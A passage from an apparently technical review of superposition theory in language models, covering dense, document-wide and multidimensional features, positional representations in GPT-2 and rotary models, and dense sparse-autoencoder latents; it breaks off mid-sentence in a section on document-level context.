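# Dense, Document-Wide and Multidimensional Features in Language Models, and Whether Superposition Theory Can Count Them

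## The sparse one-dimensional feature model and three ways to fall outside it

A neural network layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a word refers to a particular person. Researchers proposed the idea of superposition partly because language models appear to hold information about more people, places and topics than they have dimensions. Most theories of superposition treat a feature as a single number that is zero on most inputs. Some representations in language models do not fit that description. A word's position in the text has a value everywhere, the language of a document usually stays the same throughout, and the days of the week appear to lie on a circle, which takes two numbers to describe. Whether a theory of superposition can count such features depends on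 its assumptions.

### The parts of the model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector of numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and its width is $d$. In Mistral 7B, an open model, $d$ is 4,096. Each layer reads the vector, computes an output and adds it to the vector (Işık, 2026, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*).

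In the standard account, every feature has a fixed direction in this space, and the network represents the feature's value as a distance along that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this account and tests it on very small networks. The work was partly motivated by an older finding that the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. A feature's value may depend on the text in a complicated way; only the step from feature values to the activation vector has to be linear.

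A sparse feature is zero on most tokens. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature representing him would be sparse. A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is nonzero, or active. A dense feature is active on a large share of tokens, and studies often set the threshold at one token in ten.

Sparsity matters because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but exponentially many in $d$ if the angles may deviate slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite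 directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. The last two arrangements are superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) restates the rule for features of equal importance, where up to $d$ represented features can be at right angles and any more than $d$ must overlap.

Interference is the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with it. Its expected size can be estimated from the inner products between all pairs of feature directions. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), nearly all the weight in the matrix of these inner products lies on the diagonal under light compression, where the diagonal holds each direction's inner product with itself. Under heavy compression, the off-diagonal entries become substantial.

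A later layer, or a researcher, can estimate a feature's value with a linear readout: the inner product of the activation $x$ with a fixed probe vector $v$, plus a constant $c$. For feature $i$, with value $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the readout comes apart as

$$v \cdot x + c = (v \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v \cdot w_j)\, f_j + c .$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the first term signal and the sum cross-talk. Each cross-talk term is zero when its feature is zero, so sparse features interfere little with one another. A nonlinear step can remove some of the remaining cross-talk. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

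Nobody knows the directions in a real language model in advance, so researchers commonly estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many dictionary entries at once. Each entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the network. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Mistral 7B with 65,536 latents, sixteen for each dimension of the model's activations. An SAE assumes much of the theory it is used to test, because it explains every activation by a few latents with one direction each.

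### What the model assumes

With $m$ features, the model states that the activation on a token is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, w_i , \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of } f_1, \dots, f_m \text{ nonzero,}$$

where $m$ is larger than $d$ and $k$ is much smaller than $m$. Three assumptions are easy to run together here.

The features are sparse, which theorists define in two ways. Some set a hard limit $k$ on the number of active features. Others, including Elhage and colleagues, make each feature active with a small probability $p$, so that about $pm$ of the $m$ features are active on a typical input. For many independent sparse features, the two definitions are nearly equivalent because the number of active features stays close to its average. A single feature that is active on every token fits the first definition, as one of the $k$ active features, but falls outside the second because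 its probability is 1.

The features are also one-dimensional, meaning that each is a number times a fixed direction. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the toy models, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that their definition had conflated this property with linearity, by which he meant that features combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling. He considered linearity the much deeper claim. In his view, most interpretability work could adapt with little change if features turned out to have several dimensions, but a failure of linearity would send the field "back to the drawing board".

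Much of the theory of computation also assumes that features are Boolean, taking only the values 0 and 1. The results that Shi and colleagues list under computational capacity, on how wide a network must be to compute with its features, concern Boolean functions. Storage does not require this assumption, and in the toy models an active feature can take any value between 0 and 1.

Another assumption is that a feature's value on one input carries no information about its value on the next. The toy networks train on separate random vectors, with nothing that corresponds to a sequence of tokens.

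### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition shows why density matters. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent on/off features, each active with probability $p$, that share a single dimension. The dimension stores the two features with opposite signs, so its activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

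If neither feature is active, $h$ is 0 and both estimates are correct. If only the first is active, $h$ is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, which is also correct. The same holds with the roles reversed. If both are active, they cancel, so $h$ is 0 and the decoder wrongly outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability $p^2$ and gives a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total error is $2p^2$. Using the whole dimension to store one feature perfectly and always guessing 0 for the other gives an expected error of $p$. Sharing is therefore better when $2p^2 < p$, that is, when $p$ is below one half.

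| Density $p$ | Error when sharing, $2p^2$ | Error when storing one, $p$ | Variance of each feature explained when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.9 | worse than guessing the mean |

Sharing cuts the error by a factor of fifty at a density of one in a hundred, and by a factor of five at one in ten. The advantage also depends on the decoder. The best linear readout explains exactly half the variance of each feature at every density $p$, because the two features always contribute equal variance to $h$.

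The threshold of one half is specific to these two decoders. If the decoder guesses the average $p$ for the dropped feature instead of 0, its error is $p(1-p)$, and sharing beats dropping a feature only when $p$ is below one third. A different decoder would also reduce the error in the last row of the table. When both features are active 99% of the time, a decoder can read $h = 0$ as "both present". It then errs only when both are absent, which is as rare as joint activity was at a density of 1%. Being nearly always on is therefore not a major obstacle to sharing for an on/off feature, because its absences are sparse.

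This no longer works when the features take graded values. Suppose that two features are active on every input, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. One dimension can still store their difference, but even the best possible decoder then has a mean squared error of 1/24 on each feature, or 1/12 in total. Storing one feature exactly and guessing the average for the other gives the same total error, so sharing the dimension has no advantage. An always-on feature is in this situation because its value matters on every token.

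Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the two-feature problem with values between 0 and 1. As they varied the sparsity and importance of the second feature, the networks switched abruptly between not storing it, storing it in superposition and giving it the whole dimension. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version of the problem exactly and found another outcome. When the features are dense and both matter, the best weights can be nearly equal and have the same sign, so the network stores something close to the sum of the features and can't tell them apart.

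The same logic applies to larger layers. Elhage and colleagues split the training loss by the number of active features. As sparsity rises, inputs with at most one active feature dominate, and on those inputs a ReLU removes negative interference without adding error. When features are denser, inputs where interference from several features adds up matter more. Shi and colleagues give an example with three nonnegative features in a plane, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. A ReLU decoder recovers any one of them exactly if it is active alone. If all three are active with equal values, their contributions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input.

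### Three departures from the model

A feature can be active on most tokens. On those tokens it interferes with every feature whose direction overlaps its own, so the arithmetic above gives little reason to store it in shared dimensions.

Some features, such as language and topic, can be constant over a document. Shi and colleagues use one of these context features, "is written in French", as an example. In a collection where one document in a hundred is French, this feature has a density of 0.01 and counts as sparse, even though it is active throughout each French document. Suppose that two independent context features, each true of one document in a hundred, share a dimension in the way described above. Both hold in about one document in ten thousand, so the average error is as low as it would be for features that vary from token to token. But the errors all occur in those few documents,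 where the decoder decodes both features incorrectly on every token.

A feature can also need several dimensions, because its value can't be written as a single number times a fixed direction. The last two parts of this section define this condition precisely.

None of the three departures implies another. The table gives an example property for every combination. These examples show what is logically possible, and researchers may not have found all of them in a model.

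| Property | Active on most tokens | Constant over a document | Needs several dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token refers to Martin Luther King | no | no | no |
| The token begins with a space | yes | no | no |
| The text is in French, in a mostly English collection | no | yes | no |
| How formal the text is | yes | yes | no |
| The day of the week that the token names, laid out on a circle | no | no | yes |
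| The token's position, if the vectors for positions trace a curve | yes | no | yes |
| The month in which a dated letter was written, laid out on a circle | no | yes | yes |
| The time of year at which any text was written, estimated on every token | yes | yes | yes |

### When a feature needs several dimensions

Any two numbers make a point in a plane, so it takes some care to say when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of ordinary ones. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function from some of the possible inputs to a space of one or more dimensions, and call it active on those inputs. They then look at the distribution of its values over the inputs on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the space splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions:

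- The distribution is separable, which means that $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent: $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The distribution is a mixture, which means that a definite share of the active inputs falls on a lower-dimensional set where $b$ is exactly zero, while the rest falls elsewhere.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. It is genuinely multidimensional if it is irreducible and has two or more dimensions.

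Latitude and longitude, as Engels and colleagues describe them, fail the separability test. Every place has both, so the pair is not a mixture, but if the two are independent, there is no reason to treat them as one feature. Dog breeds fail the mixture test. If each breed has its own axis, a token that names a poodle has a value on the poodle axis and zero on the others. Because the breeds never occur together, they are not independent, but a set of one-dimensional features still describes them well.

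Points spread evenly around a circle pass both tests. Their coordinates are dependent, because the vertical coordinate must be zero when the horizontal one is at its extreme, and at the top or bottom when the horizontal one is zero. Rotating the circle leaves it unchanged, so the coordinates remain dependent. No straight line in the plane contains more than a negligible share of the points, which rules out a mixture.

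Taken literally, the definition can misclassify features. Mentions of real places cluster on continents, so latitude and longitude are not quite independent and would not count as separable. A feature with only seven possible values, at the corners of a heptagon, would be wrongly classed as a mixture, because a line through any two corners contains two sevenths of the cases if all seven are equally common. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so a low index means that the feature nearly splits into independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fits inside a narrow band around a line (in higher dimensions, around a flat surface), and a high value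 counts against irreducibility.

The scores behaved roughly as intended on artificial test data. One distribution had 64% of its points inside the best band and a separability index of about 0.37 bits, which marked it as a likely mixture. Another had 18% in the band and a large separability index, as an irreducible feature should. For the weekday representation in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) reported 47.5% and 0.95 bits in the conference version of their paper. The 47.5% falls between the two artificial results, and the evidence for a weekday circle comes more from comparison with other groups of latents, and from experiments that alter the circle, than from any fixed cut-off.

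Both scores describe only how the values are distributed, so they cannot show that the network uses the plane as a unit. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that the degree of reducibility given by the relaxed version may be subjective. They tried another definition based on use, which tests whether a subspace can be split into parts without changing the model's answers on a set of prompts. They did not make it their main definition because it requires choosing a task beforehand and so cannot support an open-ended search.

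In the Anthropic note, Olah instead suggested continuity as evidence that a feature is multidimensional. On his account, every point of a multidimensional feature defines a ray from the origin, along which the meaning stays fixed and only the intensity grows. Each ray acts like a one-dimensional feature, and the multidimensional feature is a continuous family of these rays in which no small set is privileged. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, Olah would take that as some evidence for a continuous family rather than a handful of separate features that happen to occur together. This criterion and the statistical one can give different answers, most obviously for the heptagon with nothing between its corners.

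### The revised superposition hypothesis

Engels and colleagues use their definition to restate the theory. In the original hypothesis, as they paraphrase it, an activation is a sum of sparse one-dimensional features, many more of them than $d$, with directions that are nearly at right angles. Their version is

$$x = \sum_i V_i\, f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is now a short vector, the value of an irreducible feature of $d_i$ dimensions, and $V_i$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $d_i$ columns that places this value in the residual stream. A one-dimensional feature is the special case in which $V_i$ has a single column. The near-right angles now hold between whole subspaces. If one takes any unit vector from the subspace of one feature and any unit vector from the subspace of another, their inner product is at most a small number $\delta$ in absolute value. Inside a feature's own subspace there is no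 such limit, and the activations for neighbouring points on a circle may be almost parallel.

The revised hypothesis is stricter than the original. Any two-dimensional feature can be written as a sum of two one-dimensional ones, so an activation that fits the revised hypothesis also fits the original. The revision adds the claim that coordinates come in groups, where the coordinates in each group depend on one another and the group cannot be divided into smaller features. Engels and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary. They found few interpretable multidimensional features and could not tell whether models have few or whether their search, which tested two dimensions at a time, missed the others.

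The revised hypothesis still assumes that features are sparse, so a feature that is active on every token fits neither version, however many dimensions it has. A circular feature that is active on one token in a thousand fits the revised version as easily as a single direction fitted the original, and the packing question becomes one about subspaces.

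## Token position and other signals active on most tokens

A token's position is a natural candidate for an always-on feature, because every token has one and a model can use it in every prediction. Attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens, compares their vectors in pairs, so the model needs some way to mark their order. Position is also convenient to study because researchers know its true value and can compare it with what they find in the residual stream.

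### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 marks word order with a learned table of 1,024 vectors, one for each position in its input. Before the first layer, it adds the vector for a token's position to the vector for the token itself. In the smallest GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers, so training could have placed all the positions along one line and left the other 767 dimensions free.

In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia plotted the positional embedding vectors and found that they form a helix. Three dimensions account for about 90% of their variance. The helix is clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia examined and fainter in the ninth, gpt2-xl. Position 0 and the last position are always outliers, and in OpenAI's versions the first hundred positions partly use other directions. Without those hundred positions, three dimensions explain substantially more of the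 variance.

A position is a single number, but the helix seems irreducible in the sense Engels and colleagues defined, because its coordinates all vary with position and so are far from independent.

Yedidia could not explain why training produces a helix. Readers of the post suggested that it helps attention find the token a fixed distance back, because moving back $N$ places on a helix is the same rotation and shift from any starting point. A straight line would need only a shift, but GPT-2 rescales every vector to a standard length before each layer uses it. This would remove much of the difference between positions on a line through the origin, which differ mainly in length. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of the positional vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions in three GPT-2 models, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

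The arithmetic in the previous section suggests that a graded value that matters on every token gains nothing from sharing a dimension. If so, a network should keep position apart from its other features. In GPT-2 small, Yedidia found that the vectors for tokens lie mostly outside the three dimensions of the helix. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, looked for the same separation in later layers. They wrote the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ as

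$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all tokens. The positional part, $\text{pos}_t$, is the average activation at position $t$ across many texts, minus $\mu$. The context part, $\text{ctx}_c$, is the average over all positions in one text, minus $\mu$. The last term is whatever remains.

In GPT-2 the positional parts trace a smooth curve in nearly every layer, although the curve may collapse in the last few. Song and Zhong estimated that it occupies about eleven dimensions. They also found that, after subtracting $\mu$ from both, the positional parts were about 0.8 times as large as the full activations. A similar low-dimensional structure remained when they ran GPT-2 on code and another model, BLOOM, on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of the text.

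They measured an overlap of 0.04 to 0.05 between the positional and context directions in GPT-2, where 0 means a right angle. They put the overlap between random directions at about 0.1, so GPT-2 separates position from context better than chance would.

### Position in models with rotary encoding

Most open models now use rotary encoding, which adds no positional vector to the residual stream. An attention head computes a query vector $q$ for the token that receives information and a key vector $k$ for each token that may supply it. Rotary encoding rotates the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ by angles proportional to $i$ and $j$. The inner product of the two rotated vectors is

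$$\langle R(i)\,q,\; R(j)\,k \rangle = q^{\top} R(j-i)\, k ,$$

which depends on the positions only through their difference. A head can therefore detect that one token is three places before another, but the encoding doesn't tell it whether they are at positions 50 and 53 or 100 and 103.

The causal mask gives a model positional information even without positional encodings. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the number of available tokens grows with position. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv et al., 2022) found that a probe could predict positions from the hidden layers of models with no positional encoding, and that the information appeared within the first few layers. The paper conjectured that these models estimate how many tokens precede the current one. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on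 Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi et al., 2023) proved that a single layer can, with suitable weights, write the absolute position into the residual stream.

A simple head shows how this is possible. The weight that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{n=0}^{i} \exp(s_{in})} ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score from the inner product above. If all the scores are equal, each of the $i+1$ available tokens gets a weight of $1/(i+1)$. Suppose that the head copies the value 1 from a marker at the start of the text and 0 from every other token. Its output is then $1/(i+1)$, which is 1 at position 0, 0.1 at position 9 and 0.001 at position 999. This code is precise near the start and coarse later on, where neighbouring positions differ by about a millionth.

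Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position affects attention in trained rotary models. For each head, they predicted the scores from the distance between two tokens, fitting a separate value for every distance, and then added the absolute positions as predictors. On average over heads, the absolute positions explained a further 1.4% of the variance in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.8% in Mistral 7B. This small effect occurs mostly in the first 25 positions.

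Ruscio and colleagues switched off the causal mask to find the effect's origin. Between 9% and 35% of the effect remained, and they attribute this remainder to content in the residual stream that varies with position. The split is approximate because the models were trained with the mask on, and the mask also changes what each head writes into the residual stream. In a smaller Llama model, they deleted the direction that best predicted position, which reduced the effect by only 3%. Position in these models is apparently not confined to a single direction.

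Song and Zhong reached a similar conclusion using averages. In Llama 2, another rotary model, the positional component occupies about nine dimensions, but its size relative to the activations is only 0.07 to 0.21, depending on the texts. It also overlaps more with context, measuring 0.19 to 0.32 on their scale, which is above their value for random directions. The evidence that networks represent position in a separate set of dimensions is therefore good for GPT-2 and weak for Llama 2.

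### Latents that follow position

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find positional signals without labels. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined the densest latents in many SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. These SAEs use the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The two densest latents were the same in every SAE. One, active on about 40% of tokens, was stronger later in the text, and the other, active on about 35%, was stronger earlier, excluding the first token. Gao and colleagues thought both would have been active more often if TopK had not cut off their lower values.

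The third densest latent, active on about 30% of tokens, responded to the first position. Its value was usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much smaller on later tokens, where it showed no visible pattern. Gao and colleagues conjectured that the small values were interference with the first-position direction. Their texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens made up less than 2% of the data, and nearly all of this latent's activity consisted of the small values. A latent can thus be dense even if the property it represents is rare. A fourth latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates, but most of its other activity also seemed unrelated to repetition.

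Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) searched for positional latents more systematically in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for each layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the usual threshold for dense latents, activation on one token in ten. They ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and, for each dense latent, projected the residual stream onto the latent's direction. They used the projection instead of the latent's activation because they suspected the direction carries positional information even when the latent is off.

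Sun and colleagues then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the projection and three distances: to the last full stop, to the last newline and to the beginning of the text. This correlation is close to 1 or −1 when one value steadily rises or falls with the other, even if the relation is not linear. They classed a latent as positional if the correlation exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occurred throughout the model.

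The distances are only proxies for what the latents represent. One paragraph latent kept its pattern when Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines for formatting, which suggests that it follows real paragraph breaks. Full stops and newlines tend to occur together, so latents for sentences and paragraphs are hard to tell apart. The test finds directions along which the projection rises or falls steadily, but a coordinate that oscillates as position increases, as on a helix, could have a correlation near zero, so the test could miss it.

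Sun and colleagues think these signals are dense because they matter at every token. To predict a full stop, for example, a model has to keep track of how far it is into the sentence.

### Whether training creates dense latents

Dense latents are puzzling because SAE training penalises or limits activity. They could represent signals that are present on most tokens, or they could be artifacts of training. Gao and colleagues showed that the settings matter. When they allowed 512 latents to be active at once on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the SAEs learned many dense latents that were noticeably harder to interpret. With that many allowed, an SAE can do well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on most tokens. This doesn't explain the dense latents that appear under much tighter limits.

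Sun and colleagues designed a test for this question, using their own TopK SAEs on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

1. They trained an SAE on the layer's activations and identified its dense latents.
2. They found the subspace spanned by the directions of these latents and set the activations to zero within it.
3. They trained a new SAE on the altered activations and counted its dense latents.
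4. For comparison, they returned to the original activations, removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, and trained a third SAE.

They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents. Removing the other subspace had no such effect. They also checked whether longer training would make dense latents disappear, but the number leveled off within about 100,000 training steps.

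### Two latents for one line

Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which Sun and colleagues call antipodal pairs. To measure this, they gave each latent $i$ the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \text{sim}(e_i, e_j)\,\text{sim}(w_i, w_j) .$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction, $e_i$ is the direction that the SAE uses to compute the latent's activation, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If another latent has nearly opposite directions for both, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and for two types of SAE.

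The pairs follow from a restriction on SAEs, whose latents can't be negative. Suppose that the residual stream contains a dense feature with direction $v$ and a value $f$ that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A latent with direction $v$ can represent only the positive values, so the SAE needs another with direction $-v$:

$$f\,v = \max(f, 0)\,v + \max(-f, 0)\,(-v) .$$

At most one latent in the pair is active on any token. If $f$ is positive about as often as negative, each latent has a density of up to one half, or less if the SAE ignores small values. A single latent could also represent $f$ if the SAE's constant term moved the starting point to the lowest value of $f$, but that latent would be active on nearly every token. With a pair, neither latent needs to be active when $f$ is close to zero. Because two latents can represent one direction, a count of dense latents may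 be up to twice the number of dense directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes an SAE designed for such anticorrelated features.

Gao and colleagues had already noticed that the first-position and repetition latents in GPT-2 always seemed to have an opposite, and that the less dense latent in each pair looked uninterpretable. They conjectured that such pairs are symptoms of optimization failure, where the less dense one cancels activity that the denser one should not have had.

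Some pairs in Gemma fit this conjecture poorly, because both members have a recognisable role. In a sample text for one pair in layer 2, one latent responds to words with substantial meaning, while its opposite responds to proper nouns and to function words such as "the" and "in". The conjecture may still be right for the first-position latent, whose small values have no known meaning. Both kinds of pair would disappear if researchers removed the direction they lie on, so the removal test can't distinguish between the two readings.

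The disagreement affects how people build SAEs. Sun and colleagues cite 2025 work by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith that removes high-frequency latents with a penalty in the training loss. If those latents are artifacts, removing them improves the dictionary. If they represent dense signals in the model, the signals remain in the activations, and the SAE has to spread them over other latents or leave them out.

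The removal test is evidence against the idea that SAE training makes some latents dense whatever the data. If most dense latents are paired, they span about half as many dimensions as the same number of unpaired latents. The control would then have removed more dimensions than the main test did, and dense latents still formed, which makes the evidence stronger. However, Sun and colleagues describe matching the number of latents, not the variance removed, so removing any subspace with as much variance as the one in the main test might have had a similar effect.

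The test also doesn't show that each dense latent corresponds to one dense feature. Several sparse features might have components in the same small subspace, so that at least one of them is active on most tokens. An SAE could cover that subspace with a few dense latents, which would also disappear when the subspace was removed. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind. Even where the features are dense, the latents may be combinations of them, because SAE training does little to favor one set of axes over another when all of them are active most of the time. The test covers only the last layer of one model, whereas sentence and paragraph latents are mostly in the first ten layers.

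### Entropy, letters and parts of speech

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into kinds, using an automatic test for each. One kind, context-binding latents, relates to what a passage is about and belongs with document-level context. The other kinds are listed below.

| Kind of latent | Test that Sun and colleagues applied | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with a distance above 0.4 in absolute value | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, whole text throughout |
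| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction in a subspace that barely affects the output | Mainly the last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses begin with the same character | Dense only in the last layer |
| Meaningful word | Score above 0.75 for predicting its activity from the part of speech | Early layers |
| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | One pair, across layers |

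Nullspace latents are the best evidence that a dense latent can have a function even when its activity looks meaningless. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on these scores, and together they form a near-nullspace of $W_U$. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect and measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lay in the subspace they span. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed their threshold of 0.2. Three quarters of those latents were dense, and this dense group made up 40% of the SAE's dense latents.

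A signal in the near-nullspace can still influence the output through normalization. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream $x$ by its root mean square, $r(x)$, in a step called RMSNorm. Let $x = a + b$, where $b$ is the part in the near-nullspace. Ignoring a learned rescaling, the logits are

$$W_U \frac{a + b}{r(a + b)} \approx \frac{W_U\, a}{r(a + b)} .$$

Only the denominator depends on $b$, so a larger $b$ shrinks all the logits by the same factor. This leaves their order unchanged and brings the probabilities closer together. With two possible tokens and logits of 4 and 0, the model gives the first token a probability of 98%. If $b$ grows until $r$ doubles, the logits become 2 and 0 and the probability falls to 88%. The entropy of the prediction, which measures its uncertainty, rises from 0.13 to 0.53 bits. The model can therefore use $b$ to adjust how confident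 its predictions are.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the nullspace latents do this. They replaced the residual stream's value along a latent's direction with a constant and measured how the entropy of the next-token prediction changed. Some nullspace latents had much larger effects than 50 random latents, especially latent 14325. Removing its signal lowered the entropy, as the equation predicts when $b$ becomes smaller.

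They then repeated the experiment with the RMSNorm divisor frozen at its original value, so that changing $b$ could no longer rescale the logits. The effect on entropy became much smaller, which indicates that most of it had passed through the normalization. The combined activity of latent 14325 and its opposite also correlated strongly with output entropy. Removing other nullspace latents had a negligible effect, and their function is unknown.

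Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that begin with the same letter. For one such latent, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R. Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents in layer 25, of which 21 were dense, about a fifth of the dense latents in that layer. The seven single-letter latents they list as dense have densities between 0.11 and 0.16, only slightly above their cut-off. Latents for longer beginnings, such as "br", have densities of about 0.006. Whether an alphabet latent is dense depends on how common its letters are, and the standard sparse model could accommodate these latents with little change.

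Meaningful-word latents separate nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. Sun and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a set of English texts labelled by part of speech. They scored how well a token's category predicted whether a latent was active, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual categories such as verbs predicted poorly, but the five categories combined scored about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. That is above chance but not perfect, and the latents may follow some other property that overlaps with these categories.

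Sun and colleagues found one antipodal pair of dense latents that reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The pair persisted when they changed the dictionary size and the sparsity, but it had no obvious interpretation. An SAE reduces its error most by reconstructing high-variance directions, and it could use dense latents for that alone. This would explain only a small fraction of the dense latents, because the others had no large share of their length even in the top five components.

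More than half of the dense latents fit none of the kinds that Sun and colleagues could explain. Their criteria for an explanation were also lenient. They classified nullspace latents by direction, even when removing one had no measurable effect. The set of dense latents probably changes through the model. Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces that dense latents span in different layers and found one group of similar subspaces in layers 0 to 4 and another in layers 10 to 22, with a marked change in the last few layers.

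### Very large activations and attention sinks

Some signals have a large effect on a model although they carry almost no information about the text. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last. Researchers call such large values massive activations. Gao and colleagues found that their SAEs reconstructed this vector very accurately relative to its length, but replacing it with the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions. They suggest that the model mainly uses the vector when later tokens attend to it.

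Those tokens often give the first position a large share of their attention, which makes it an attention sink. In Qwen-2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found heads that put up to 99% of their attention there on average. To test whether sinks collect information about the text, they trained probes to recognise which of four topics a passage was about. The probes did no better than chance (25%) at the positions that received the most attention. Their best accuracy, about 40%, was at positions that received less than 1% of the attention.

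In models that place a fixed marker at the start of every text, the marker's vector at each layer is the same for every text, because the causal mask lets the marker attend only to itself. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this on eight prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vector at position 0 was identical across the prompts and had a length of about 594, roughly fourteen times what is typical at later positions. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with a length of about 265.

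The signal becomes always-on when attention heads copy it to other tokens. Ruscio and colleagues compared the outputs of heads at position 64 across different texts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the 10% of heads that attended most to the start had outputs with an average cosine similarity of 0.66 between texts, compared with 0.14 for the 10% that attended least. The heads that attend most to the start add a similar vector to the residual stream whatever the text is about. Part of what they add may still be useful, because the share of attention that goes to the start can change with position, as in the head that outputs $1/(i+1)$. A fixed vector scaled by that share would then encode position. In Llama-3.2-3B with the causal mask switched off, replacing the start marker's embedding with a random token's reduced the remaining effect of absolute position by 40% over the first five positions.

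Qwen-2.5-3B has no fixed start marker, so its attention sink falls on whichever token comes first, and the signal there varies from text to text. For two heads in layer 5, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of their output.

A dense signal with exactly the same value on every token would be the easiest to accommodate. It would shift each readout by a fixed amount, which the constant $c$ in the linear readout can cancel, and an SAE can absorb it into its own constant term. However, Sun and colleagues found some very dense latents that point along that constant term, perhaps because the signal is not quite constant. A constant can't correct for position, because position changes from one token to the next, so a readout has to separate it from everything else on each token.

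## Document-level context and beliefs about the source

A single density figure does not show that language and topic vary between documents but hardly at all within one. Token position, by contrast, changes with every token, in much the same way in every text.

### Density over a corpus and within a document

Suppose that document $D$ has $n_D$ tokens and that a feature is active on $a_D$ of them. The feature's density within the document is $q_D = a_D / n_D$. Its density over the whole corpus is

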